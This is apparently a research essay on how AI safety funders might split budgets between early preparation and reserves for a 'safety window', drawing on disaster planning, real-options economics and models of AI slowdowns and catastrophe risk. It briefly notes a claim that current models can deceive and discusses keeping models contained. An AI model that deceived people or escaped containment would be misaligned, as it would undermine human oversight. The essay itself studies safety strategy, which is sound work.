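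Reserves depend on warnings in the same way. Before floods in southern France in 2002, forecasts gave the emergency services time to move 22 of the country's 26 rescue helicopters into the area. The local services thought this saved about a hundred lives. The forecasts helped because the helicopters and crews already existed. A country without helicopters couldn't have bought them in that time, however much money it had set aside.

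### The price of warning people sooner

An alarm that goes off sooner is usually less reliable. In an example from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a forecaster predicts a flood when the flow upstream reaches a certain level. With a low trigger level, 36 percent of the forecasts were correct, and people had at least 30 minutes' warning 69 percent of the time. Doubling the level made more than 80 percent of the forecasts correct, but only about 40 percent gave more than 30 minutes' warning.

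False alarms also make later warnings less effective. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter estimated that expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This effect was about as large as that of lead time, so they doubted that the National Weather Service could reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in order to warn of more tornadoes.

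Tornado warnings are common enough for people to learn how often they are wrong. Anyone who declares that a safety window has opened would probably do so only once or twice, so a single false alarm could do much more to reduce trust in later warnings. Hallegatte gives the example of New Orleans, where two unnecessary evacuations made it harder to persuade people to leave before Hurricane Katrina. This is only one city, and nobody has measured the effect there, but it is arguably a better comparison for AI than thousands of tornado warnings. The risk of losing trust is another reason to begin with steps that are easy to reverse.

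### What carries over to AI

The dollar ratios from disaster spending don't apply to AI safety, even as rough guides. An engineer can estimate from old records how often a river floods and can test a stronger roof before anyone needs it. Nobody has records of earlier safety windows, and the most useful safety measures may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet.

Returns calculated after a disaster overstate what a planner could have expected beforehand. One of the Institute's examples is a California brewery that spent $11 million on strengthening its buildings just before an earthquake and saved $2 billion, about 180 times the cost. If the chance of such an earthquake had been 5 percent, the expected return would have been about nine times the cost. With AI, the chance that a particular preparation will be needed is a guess, and if that guess is off by a factor of ten, the expected return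 will be too.

That guess matters less when a preparation has everyday benefits. Farmers use weather forecasts in years without a disaster, and a company can similarly use good monitoring to catch ordinary errors and intruders even if a safety window never opens. When two preparations look equally useful for the window, the one with everyday uses is the safer choice.

The levelling-off probably applies to only some of the work inside the window. Stopping a training run or locking down a data centre is like carrying furniture upstairs, because more time adds little once the job is done. Research can keep using extra time, since one result often suggests the next experiment. A planner could list the emergency actions that are ready and add up how long they would take. If they would take three weeks, a longer window helps only to the extent that people can find new things to do, so the value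 of the extra time depends on having researchers and a reserve.

The need to combine warnings with preparation carries over best to AI safety, because it doesn't depend on how often disasters happen. In the invented case, each unit of reserve that people can absorb produces a full unit of value. Suppose instead that four things have to go right: someone detects the opening of the window, decision-makers accept it, suitable staff are free, and they choose useful work. If each has an independent 80 percent chance, a unit of reserve is worth only 0.41 on average. A unit of preparation keeps 0.40, so holding a reserve gains almost nothing. This comparison slightly understates the reserve's relative value, because using the preparation may require some of the same steps.

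Making one of the four steps certain would raise the value of each unit of reserve from 0.41 to 0.51. With the reserves from the invented case, this adds about 0.5 units of value in a three-month window, 5 in a 12-month window and 10 in a 36-month window. Rehearsing the response is therefore most valuable to a funder who plans to rely on the reserve. The least reliable step is the best place to start, because a 20-point improvement multiplies the response's effectiveness by 1.5 if the step starts at 40 percent, but by only 1.25 if it starts at 80 percent.

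## Paying for a longer window instead

A funder who doesn't know the length of the window, W, may still be able to change it. Governments and companies can slow AI development, and money and political effort can make them more likely to do so. In the invented case, each month added to a window adds three units of value until the window reaches 22 months, and nothing after that. Since preparation keeps 40 percent of its value, an extra month before that point is worth giving up as much as 7.5 units of preparation, the same as cutting a month of lag.

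A campaign may fail, though. Suppose one costs 20 units and would add a year to a three-month window. Success is worth 36 units, and the money would otherwise buy preparation worth eight, so the campaign needs at least a 22 percent chance of success. With a 36-month window, it would not be worth the money even if it were certain to work.

This calculation counts only one funder's gain. A slowdown gives more time to everyone who works on safety, so ten similar funders might together gain 360 units from the same year. Each of them would still prefer the others to pay for the campaign.

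### Proposals for slowing down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four measures that the US government could impose on AI companies. Its example figures are tentative.

| Measure | Example | What inspectors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips |
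| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models help with the research |
| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The group would start with the pause, which takes the least preparation. It would then replace the pause with either minimum shares or the rule on older models, and introduce the cap on risk once competent assessors exist. Because a company could pass off capability research as safety research, it would have to publish nearly all the research it did with its safety computing power. Its competitors would then share the benefit of any cheating.

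The next month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for gaining "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when researchers would have learned little from spending longer studying models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Today's models can do both. If he is right, a month added inside the safety window is worth more than a month added before it opens.

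A measure that delays AI may only postpone the start of the safety window without lengthening it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a speed limit to Amodei's proposals for legislation, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. If the safety window runs roughly from the first of these points to the second, the wait would lengthen it by 1.5 to three months, which is worth 4.5 to nine units in the invented case.

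Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. In Lifland's model, keeping this up throughout would delay the start of the window by about two weeks and its end by about four, making the window about two weeks longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues gains only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. All these delays are medians with wide uncertainty.

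The choice of measure also affects when the extra time comes. The AI Futures Project found that fixed shares of computing power add most of their time while AI is still relatively weak, whereas the rule on older models slows progress more once AI is strong. In August the group considered a well-run cap on risk the ideal, but by December it favoured limits on the computing power used for AI research and argued against relying on risk assessments for now.

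### Objections to slowing down

One country can slow down only until a rival threatens to overtake it. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind the United States, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A US slowdown could therefore lengthen the window by about a year at most. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, and a slowdown that long would probably require an agreement with China that both sides keep.

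*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the leader may pause while the country behind sprints. The country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The model is only theoretical, but it suggests that sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with China could protect a slowdown better than export controls. Racing may not protect the American lead either. The AI Futures Project points out that US companies can't yet stop other states from stealing their models, so a slowdown spent improving security might leave those companies further ahead.

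Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. People would still have today's AI, which would make up for part of the loss. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* predicts that they will support years of growth as data centres expand. But today's models wouldn't help someone who needs a cure that only stronger AI could find. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, would limit the loss by slowing down only once AI research crosses a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move people and computing power into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely.

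The most immediate obstacle is that the US government has refused to support a slowdown. President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but Rodriguez points out that none of the companies wants to slow down first. Beijing did not welcome the proposal either. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

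A funder in late 2026 would therefore need good reasons to put the chance of a mandatory year-long slowdown above 22 percent. Smaller measures, such as longer waiting periods, are more likely to be adopted because some companies already accept the idea, but they add much less time.

### What extra time can buy

Even a slowdown that everyone accepted could make things worse, because people would be exposed for longer to models that are already dangerous. Gan includes this danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, his model of the 18 months after coding is automated. Its main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than estimates from data, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and a 40 percent chance with a cap on risk. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of its output.

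A company in the model divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger of every later model. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already, is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of making a stronger one) × e^(−S)

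Slowing down adds the danger of running each model for more months but doesn't change the total danger of making stronger ones. A slower path is therefore more dangerous than a faster one unless people learn something useful in the extra time.

Gan then supposes that a government makes two promises. It will keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and it won't let any level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. He works out the least time that this requires:

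1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting it by that factor takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

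The promises look compatible only if safety research achieves at least 57 percent of what the scenario assumes. Below that, 30 months is too short and no policy can keep both. The assumed productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that a cap would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause.

The 17.2 months also leave no computing power for developing AI. Gan's practical policy, "learn-then-replay", begins with a year in which the company puts everything into safety research and its AI doesn't improve. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can then repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and put the remaining 87.5 percent into safety.

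Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the company can keep the promises with 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose only 4.1 percent.

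Gan starts his calculation when the window opens, but his numbers can also be used to value earlier work. Each halving of the danger beforehand saves 2.9 months inside the window. Two halvings would cut the minimum from 17.2 months to 11.3, and safety research would need to be only 38 percent as productive as assumed for the promises to remain possible. A funder can therefore ask whether the same money is more likely to halve the danger once more or to make the window 2.9 months longer.

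How much time early work saves depends on how companies use the window. If they still devote only 5 percent of their computing power to safety, a halving takes about eight months, so early work saves more time when companies won't change their priorities. It saves less if the knowledge goes out of date. If a halving achieved beforehand kept 40 percent of its value, as preparation does in the invented case, it would save about 1.2 months at the faster rate.

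### More safety research without more time

Companies could also do more safety research in the same window. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses a similar model to ask whether the extra computing power should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research makes the window longer. If it comes from customers, AI advances as fast as before, but safety knowledge grows faster.

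Gan allows customers to lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the 18 months. Within that limit, taking computing power from customers and concentrating the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. Early safety work protects more of the remaining development, and it takes computing power from customers before better models make that power more valuable to them.

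Slowing capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point. This is weaker evidence against lengthening the window than it seems, because the result depends on delay depriving customers of a lot of services. Gan assumes that once development is complete, customers get the computing power that capability research no longer needs, so every month of delay makes them wait longer for it. If they would end up with less than 63.5 percent of all computing power, or if the limit on lost services is three times as high, slowing capability research becomes the option that improves safety with less loss of services.

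According to its accounts for 2026, one leading AI company spent at least 73 percent of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers. By Gan's calculation, capability research should be worthwhile in that case too. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still far worse than the 8 percent chance under learn-then-replay, so a year's delay would be very valuable if a government could arrange it.

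### When a pause does most good

The benefit of a pause may depend on when in the window it starts. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan tests a 12-month pause in which a company moves its computing power from capability research to safety, then resumes its original path a year late. Pausing at the start of the 18 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better.

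Waiting to pause helps if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to pause is just after month nine. Pausing at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start. With only one of these changes, waiting is barely better than pausing at the start.

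Very late pauses raise the total risk. Three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A pause becomes harmful if it begins after month 15.9 with the usual 5 percent of computing power on safety, or after month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's example of a simple pause.

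A planner who isn't sure when to pause should therefore pause too early rather than too late. Starting nine months too early loses about three percentage points in Gan's example, while a pause near the end can do more harm than good. Recognition lag is another reason to aim early, since people who aim for month 14 but notice two months late would start at month 16.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more favourable to late pauses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. On these numbers, launching it immediately is better for them than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent.

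In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger quickly enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work halves the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If safety work removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait falls to about eight months. At that slower rate, with an initial risk of 5 percent, it is best not to wait. Very fast progress also shortens the best wait, because the danger soon becomes small.

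Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends developing highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause at that point lets people study the system they are worried about. Gan's objection applies less to this kind of pause if the company can keep the model contained, though the break-ins of 2026 give reason to doubt that it can. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

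Gan's scenario would justify a year's delay even by Bostrom's standard. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5 percent of them die each year, while Gan's 12-month pauses cut the risk of catastrophe by about 45 to 60 percentage points. Gan and Bostrom therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is and how much safer a year of work would make it. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and counting them would probably favour a longer wait.

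### Preparing to slow down

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a simple pause today with almost no setup, but that preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. It recommends that companies begin by trying out a minimum share of computing power for published safety research, set somewhere between 5 and 20 percent. Officials could meanwhile choose auditors, negotiate their access and test ways of checking how companies use their chips. The group's members disagree about whether companies should slow down sharply now, but they all support a moderate trial. Fist and Khan likewise want the government to start with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

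These trials are a better use of money than a campaign that succeeds only if a government orders a full year's delay. In Gan's model, a company that moves from 5 to 20 percent gains safety knowledge about 1.5 times as fast, even if the window never gets longer. The trials will also let a government act faster if it later changes its mind.

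## Deciding what to build now and what to keep open

A company can test reserving a small minimum share of its computing power for safety research. This costs little and keeps open the option of a larger slowdown. Many other preparations also have a cheap first step. Whether a funder should take only that step, finish the project now, or wait depends on how much of the money it could recover, what it expects to learn, and how long the work takes.

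### The value of waiting

A hypothetical project, separate from the case with a budget of 100 units, is worth 30 units if it is ready when people need it, and there is a 50% chance that they will need it. Building it costs 10 units, which the funder can't get back. Building it now therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 units, which is better than doing nothing.

But suppose the funder can wait to find out whether people will need the project and still build it in time. It then pays the 10 units only in the half of cases where the project is useful, so the expected value is 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10. This is five units more than building now, so postponing a project can be better even when the project is worth more than it costs. The five extra units are the option value of waiting, which is the value added by keeping later choices open.

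Economists studied the value of keeping options open for wilderness before they applied the idea to business. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people could develop at any time but never restore. Because people would learn more about the value of the untouched land, leaving it alone for now was worth more than current estimates would suggest. Claude Henry made a similar argument about irreplaceable assets in the same year. The OECD says this kind of value requires uncertainty, a choice that is hard to reverse, and an opportunity to learn more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment applied the same reasoning to companies deciding when to build factories. It is called real-options reasoning because the chance to invest later resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not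 the obligation, to buy something at a set price.

If the funder could sell an unneeded project for six units, building now would be worth eight units instead of five, and waiting would add only two. Computer chips are fairly easy to resell, so there is less reason to wait before buying them than before building a tool that works only with one company's models.

The gain from waiting doesn't depend on how valuable the project is. When people need the project, the funder pays 10 and gets the full benefit whether or not it waited. Waiting helps only when nobody needs the project, so waiting would still add five units if the project were worth 300. Economists call this the bad news principle. *Investment under Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which the choices of students and professional traders broadly fitted the theory.

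### What changes when building takes time

The bad news principle assumes that people can act on good news. Suppose a project takes nine months to build, and the warning comes two months before people need the project. A funder who waits for the warning gets nothing. Building now is better than waiting by 5 units if the project is worth 30, and by 140 if it is worth 300.

In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange made this point about companies. In their model, a firm decides when to enter a market with an unpredictable price. If the firm can start selling at once, uncertainty makes it wait for a higher price. But if it needs years to build a factory, waiting could make it miss a period of high prices. Starting early is also less risky than it seems, because the firm can still leave the market if the price is low when the factory is ready. Sødal's *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with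 Investment Lags* (2001) compares early investment to insurance against missing those profits.

Sødal also found that a technical error had affected all of Bar-Ilan and Strange's numerical results. His corrected version gives the price at which a firm should invest:

| Yearly volatility of the price | No build time | Six-year build time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 10% | 1.243 | 1.146 |
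| 14% | 1.312 | 1.151 |
| 32% | 1.586 | 1.112 |
| 71% | 2.221 | 1.031 |
| 100% | 2.753 | 1.078 |

At every level of uncertainty, the firm with the six-year build should accept a lower price than the firm that can start at once. As uncertainty rises from 14 to 71 percent, the price it should accept falls. But that price never drops below 1.025, which is what the firm would need if it knew the future price. Bar-Ilan and Strange had reported that it would drop below 1.025 at a moderate level of uncertainty, but Sødal found that, at that level, this would happen only if the factory took more than 12 years to build. Build time therefore removes much of the reason to wait, but it seldom justifies starting sooner than a firm with no uncertainty would.

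Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, found much the same for an electricity company that has to meet unpredictable demand. Going from very little uncertainty to a lot makes the company start about a year later if a power plant takes one year to build, but slightly earlier if it takes eight. A company that can build quickly holds back because it can soon fix a shortage but can't get rid of an unneeded plant, whereas one that builds slowly can't quickly fix either mistake.

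A long build time weakens the case for waiting, but how long it has to be depends on the cost of a shortage relative to idle capacity. In a version of the model that doesn't discount future costs, uncertainty stops affecting the decision once the build time exceeds a certain length. That length is about 10 months if a unit of shortage costs two and a half times as much as a unit of idle capacity, and more than seven years if it costs only a tenth as much. A shortage of safety work could do far more harm than a surplus, so a build time of a few months may be enough to weaken the case for waiting. The comparison is loose, though, because an electricity company builds plants repeatedly to meet growing demand, while a safety window opens only once.

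Data on companies mostly support the older advice to wait. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that American manufacturers invested less when they faced more uncertainty. This finding is an average, so slow projects could still be an exception. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that uncertainty lowers investment when build times are short. When build times are long enough, investment first rises and then falls as uncertainty grows.

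### Three plans for one project

The funder in the invented example has a third choice. It can pay two units now for a first stage, after which completing the project costs 12 units and takes three months. This costs 14 units in total instead of 10, but it cuts six months from the time needed after a warning.

| Warning | Build everything now | Build the first stage now and finish after the warning | Wait for the warning |
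|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 × 30 − 10 = **5** | −2, too late to finish | 0, too late to build |
| 6 months | 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 | 0.5 × (30 − 12) − 2 = **7** | 0, too late to build |
| 12 months | 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 | 0.5 × (30 − 12) − 2 = 7 | 0.5 × (30 − 10) = **10** |

With 12 months' warning, a funder who had already paid for the first stage could ignore that stage and build the ordinary way for 10 units. That would bring the staged plan to eight units, which is still less than waiting.

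The best plan also depends on how likely people are to need the project. With six months' warning, building only the first stage now is best if the chance is between 11 and 67 percent. Above that range the funder should build everything now, and below it do nothing. With 12 months' warning, building now is no better than waiting, however likely the need.

A real funder won't know how much warning it will get. Suppose two, six and 12 months are equally likely. Averaged over the three cases, building now is worth five units, the staged plan about 4.3 and waiting about 3.3. The funder should build now because a short warning ruins the other two plans. This holds even though the average warning is just under seven months, which would seem to favour the staged plan. If the warning will be either two or six months, the staged plan is better only when the chance of six months is at least 78 percent.

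The example assumes that a finished project doesn't go out of date. If the project would keep less than two thirds of its value until people needed it, building it now would lose money. In that case, with only two months' warning, it would be best not to build the project at all. Leaving the last stage until later also lets the builders fit it to the AI systems they face.

### Buying a first stage

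A good first stage saves a lot of time for little money, which a design alone often doesn't do. If a secure data centre takes four years, including one for design, a finished design still leaves three years of construction. In the main invented case, a 12-month window leaves only 13 months after the warning, so the design alone would be useless. The funder would have to pay in advance for the slow parts of construction, perhaps the building and its power supply, and leave the quicker parts for later. A design alone works better for things that people can build quickly once they know what they want, such as an extra monitoring system or a plan for cutting a research network off from the internet.

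Computing power suits a different kind of contract. A safety team can buy a call right, which lets it use a certain number of chips at a set price. Suppose the right costs 1 unit, the set price is 10 units, and the chips will cost 30 units on the open market once the window opens. If the team has an even chance of needing the chips, its expected cost is 6 units with the contract and 15 without it.

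The supplier will be most tempted to break the contract when chips are scarce and another buyer offers 30. If there is a 50 percent chance that the supplier honors the contract, and the team otherwise pays the market price, the expected cost rises from six units to 11. The contract should therefore identify the chips, say how quickly the supplier must hand them over and which customers will lose them, and set a penalty larger than the supplier could gain by selling to someone else. Shares in a chip company, which Cotra suggested holding, would help pay the higher price but would not entitle the shareholder to any chips.

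Draft legislation can work similarly if someone keeps it current and a legislator is ready to introduce it. Legislators can also pass a law early and have some of its duties begin only when a stated condition is met. Sarma and colleagues describe a case where this would help. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before they pay more to workers displaced by AI, but they need years to set up better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, so they have to start that work before the signs appear.

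Standby agreements do the same for staff. A researcher might agree to join an emergency project within two weeks, and their employer might agree in advance to release them. The funder pays a yearly fee and arranges security checks, contracts and computer access beforehand, since any of these could take longer than two weeks. It should also ask whether the researcher has promised to help anyone else. Someone on standby for three organisations can usually keep all three promises because their emergencies rarely coincide, but when a safety window opens, all three may call in the same week. A supplier that has sold rights to more chips than it owns has the same problem.

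### When a reserve is not an option

Holding money in reserve keeps options open only if people can turn the money into something useful in time. With two months' warning, a funder that holds 10 units for the nine-month project cannot build it in time. In the main invented case, a funder that holds all 100 units in reserve for a three-month window has no useful way to spend 95 of them.

Building the first stage of a project early can make money held in reserve usable later. If a funder spends two units on the first stage, six months' warning is enough to spend another 12 units finishing the project. But the first stage is worthless if nobody has kept those 12 units. A funder with exactly 10 units can build the whole project now but can't afford the staged plan, which costs 14. A funder who has built five first stages but kept only 12 units can finish only one project, even if the window makes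 all five necessary at once.

To check a reserve, a funder can ask what each large sum would buy, who would sell it, when it would start to help, and who could approve the payment. If nobody can answer, the money is only savings, and the funder could spend some of it on a first stage or a standby contract, or build something now.

### How options go wrong

A safety option may lapse without anyone noticing, unlike a financial option, which has a written expiry date. A bill expires if the US Congress doesn't pass it by the end of its two-year term. A researcher on standby might take a job at an AI company, or a supplier might discontinue the chips named in a contract. With six months' warning, the staged plan is better than building now only if the first stage has at least a 78 percent chance of still working. If that chance is 80 percent, and there is an independent 90 percent chance that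 the warning comes early enough, the combined chance is 72 percent, so the funder should build now.

Somebody should therefore keep a list of the options, with a renewal date and a responsible person for each. Occasional tests would catch problems that the list misses. For example, a team could ask its supplier for a day's use of a few of the promised chips, or ask its standby researchers when they could start.

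Upkeep can also make keeping an option open worse than finishing the project. With six months of warning, the staged plan is worth two units more than building now. If upkeep is 0.1 units a month higher for the first stage than for the finished project, that advantage disappears after 20 months. An option that makes sense for a window expected next year may therefore be a poor choice for one expected in five years.

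However, funders may be too quick to stop paying for upkeep when forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues warn that starting and stopping long-term investments as timelines shift is costly. In Sødal's model, when the price is moderately volatile, at about 22 percent a year, a firm that could restart at once should leave the market when the price falls to 0.735, but one that would need six years to restart should stay until it falls to 0.640. Likewise, if a single forecast moves back by a year, a funder should be slow to break up a team that took years to train.

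"Keeping our options open" can also be an excuse for putting off a decision. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But people learn much of what they need to know about safety work by trying it. A company that postpones its first monitoring system won't learn which alerts its staff ignore, so waiting another year may leave it no better informed. In such cases the need to learn is a reason to start, at least on a small scale.

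Anyone who wants to wait should say what they expect to learn, when, and which decision it could change. They should also set a date by which they will decide even if the information hasn't come. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying reassessment to observable signs, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. These are sensible times to review a plan, but the second may come too late to start a slow project, because the safety window may already be open by then and could close before an 18-month project finishes. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, the most important decisions may come before the evidence is clear.

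Acting early can also do harm by ruling out a better choice. Suppose a funder who waits could build an improved version of the project, worth 50 units, for the same 10 units, and that building the first version now would prevent this. With 12 months' warning, this option raises the advantage of waiting from five units to 15. With two months' warning, it makes no difference, because nobody could finish the improved version in time.

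Rules can close off choices in this way. Sarma and colleagues note that premature or badly designed regulation may favour large AI companies over start-ups and concentrate power in a few of them. It may also discourage research, and nobody can later count the projects that never started. A rule that expires after two years unless legislators renew it carries less of this risk, though companies may already have changed their plans to suit it.

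Doing nothing can be just as hard to reverse as acting. For example, AI systems may lose readable reasoning, or a country may be willing to accept limits only before it takes the lead. In these cases option value favours acting early, because waiting removes the choice. When two plans look about equally good, a funder should prefer the one that would be easier to undo a year later. A temporary standard for readable reasoning would be easy to undo, since companies can drop it if it turns out to be unnecessary.

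## Dividing a budget across possible window lengths

Deciding project by project doesn't settle how large the reserve should be. In the invented case, the best reserve is five units for a three-month window, 50 for a 12-month window and the full 100 for a 36-month window. A funder who doesn't know which window is coming has to choose one reserve for all three.

Moving a unit of money from preparation to the reserve gives up q for certain. It gains a full unit only if the window turns out to be long enough for people to absorb it. The funder should therefore keep adding to the reserve as long as

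P(kU > R) > q

where P is the probability that people can absorb more than the reserve already holds. Shopkeepers face the same choice when they order newspapers they can't return, and operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem.

Suppose the three lengths are equally likely. People can absorb the first five units of reserve in any of the windows. They can absorb units six to 50 only if the window lasts 12 or 36 months, which has a 67 percent chance, and units 51 to 100 only if it lasts 36 months, which has a 33 percent chance. Preparation keeps 40 percent of its value, which is less than 67 percent but more than 33 percent, so the funder should stop adding to the reserve at 50 units.

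| Reserve | Total value, 3 months | 12 months | 36 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all preparation) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 50 | 25 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| 75 | 15 | 60 | 85 | 53.3 |
| 100 (all reserve) | 5 | 50 | 100 | 51.7 |
| Best reserve for each length | 43 | 70 | 100 | 71 |

A funder who planned for the average window length of 17 months would choose a reserve of 75. This loses only 1.7 units here, but it would lose 6.7 if preparation kept 60 percent of its value.

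The last row shows what a funder could achieve by knowing the window's length in advance, so that knowledge is worth 16 units. A single yes-or-no answer would provide more than half of that. Learning only whether the window will last three months is worth 9.3 units, and learning only whether it will last 36 months is worth 10.

The best reserve now depends on q, which had no effect when the length was known. The funder needs only a rough estimate of q, because the best reserve is 50 units for any q between 33 and 67 percent. Below that range the funder should hold the whole budget in reserve, and above it only five units.

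The probabilities don't have to be exact either. With q at 40 percent, the best reserve stays at 50 unless the chance of a three-month window rises above 60 percent or the chance of a 36-month window rises above 40 percent. Near these limits a mistake does very little harm, because the two uses of the money are worth almost the same.

A funder should also allow for the chance that nobody recognises the window in time. If that chance is above 40 percent, the best reserve falls from 50 to 5.

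Using published forecasts instead of the invented probabilities can change the answer greatly. Lifland gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive less than three years after the automation of coding, which leaves a 40 percent chance of a longer wait. If the safety window lasted as long as that period, the chance that it exceeds 22 months would be above 40 percent, and the funder should hold the whole budget in reserve. If it lasted only half as long, the best reserve would be 80. Lifland was timing a different period, so neither reserve is a recommendation, but the difference between them shows how much the best reserve depends on where the window is thought to begin and end.

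### Diminishing returns

The averages in the table weight every unit of value equally, but the first 20 units of safety work may matter far more than the last 20. One way to allow for this is to assume that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total, so that each doubling of the total raises the chance by the same amount.

Using the logarithm makes no difference when the three lengths are equally likely, and the best reserve is still 50. It matters more when a short window is the most likely. Suppose the chances are one half for three months and one quarter each for 12 and 36 months. If every unit counts equally, the best reserve is again 50, because there is a 50 percent chance that the window is long enough for people to absorb units six to 50. With the logarithm, the best reserve falls to about 23.

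The smaller reserve raises the total in a three-month window from 25 to 36 units and lowers it in the longer windows from 70 to 54. The average falls by almost three units. The funder accepts this because the gain in the three-month window is proportionally larger (44%) than the loss in the longer windows (about 23%).

This assumes that the funder supplies all the safety work. If others contributed 500 units in every window, the funder's share would barely change the total, so each of its units would count about equally and the best reserve would return to 50. The result changes much more if others' contribution depends on the length of the window.

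### Working on the neglected case

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the same logarithm to compare work aimed at AI that comes soon with work aimed at AI that comes later. "Soon" (S) meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and "later" (L) meant 20 to 70 years away. If nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work on it adds about the same chance of solving it. The benefit of one more unit is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant work that anyone will have done before people need the solution. That gives

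v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of an extra unit of work now, p is the probability of facing a given scenario, and n is how relevant today's work will be to it. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, whose product is 3.3. By these estimates, direct work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as direct work on the later one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely. Most of the advantage came from the last ratio, because people would have decades longer to work on the later problem.

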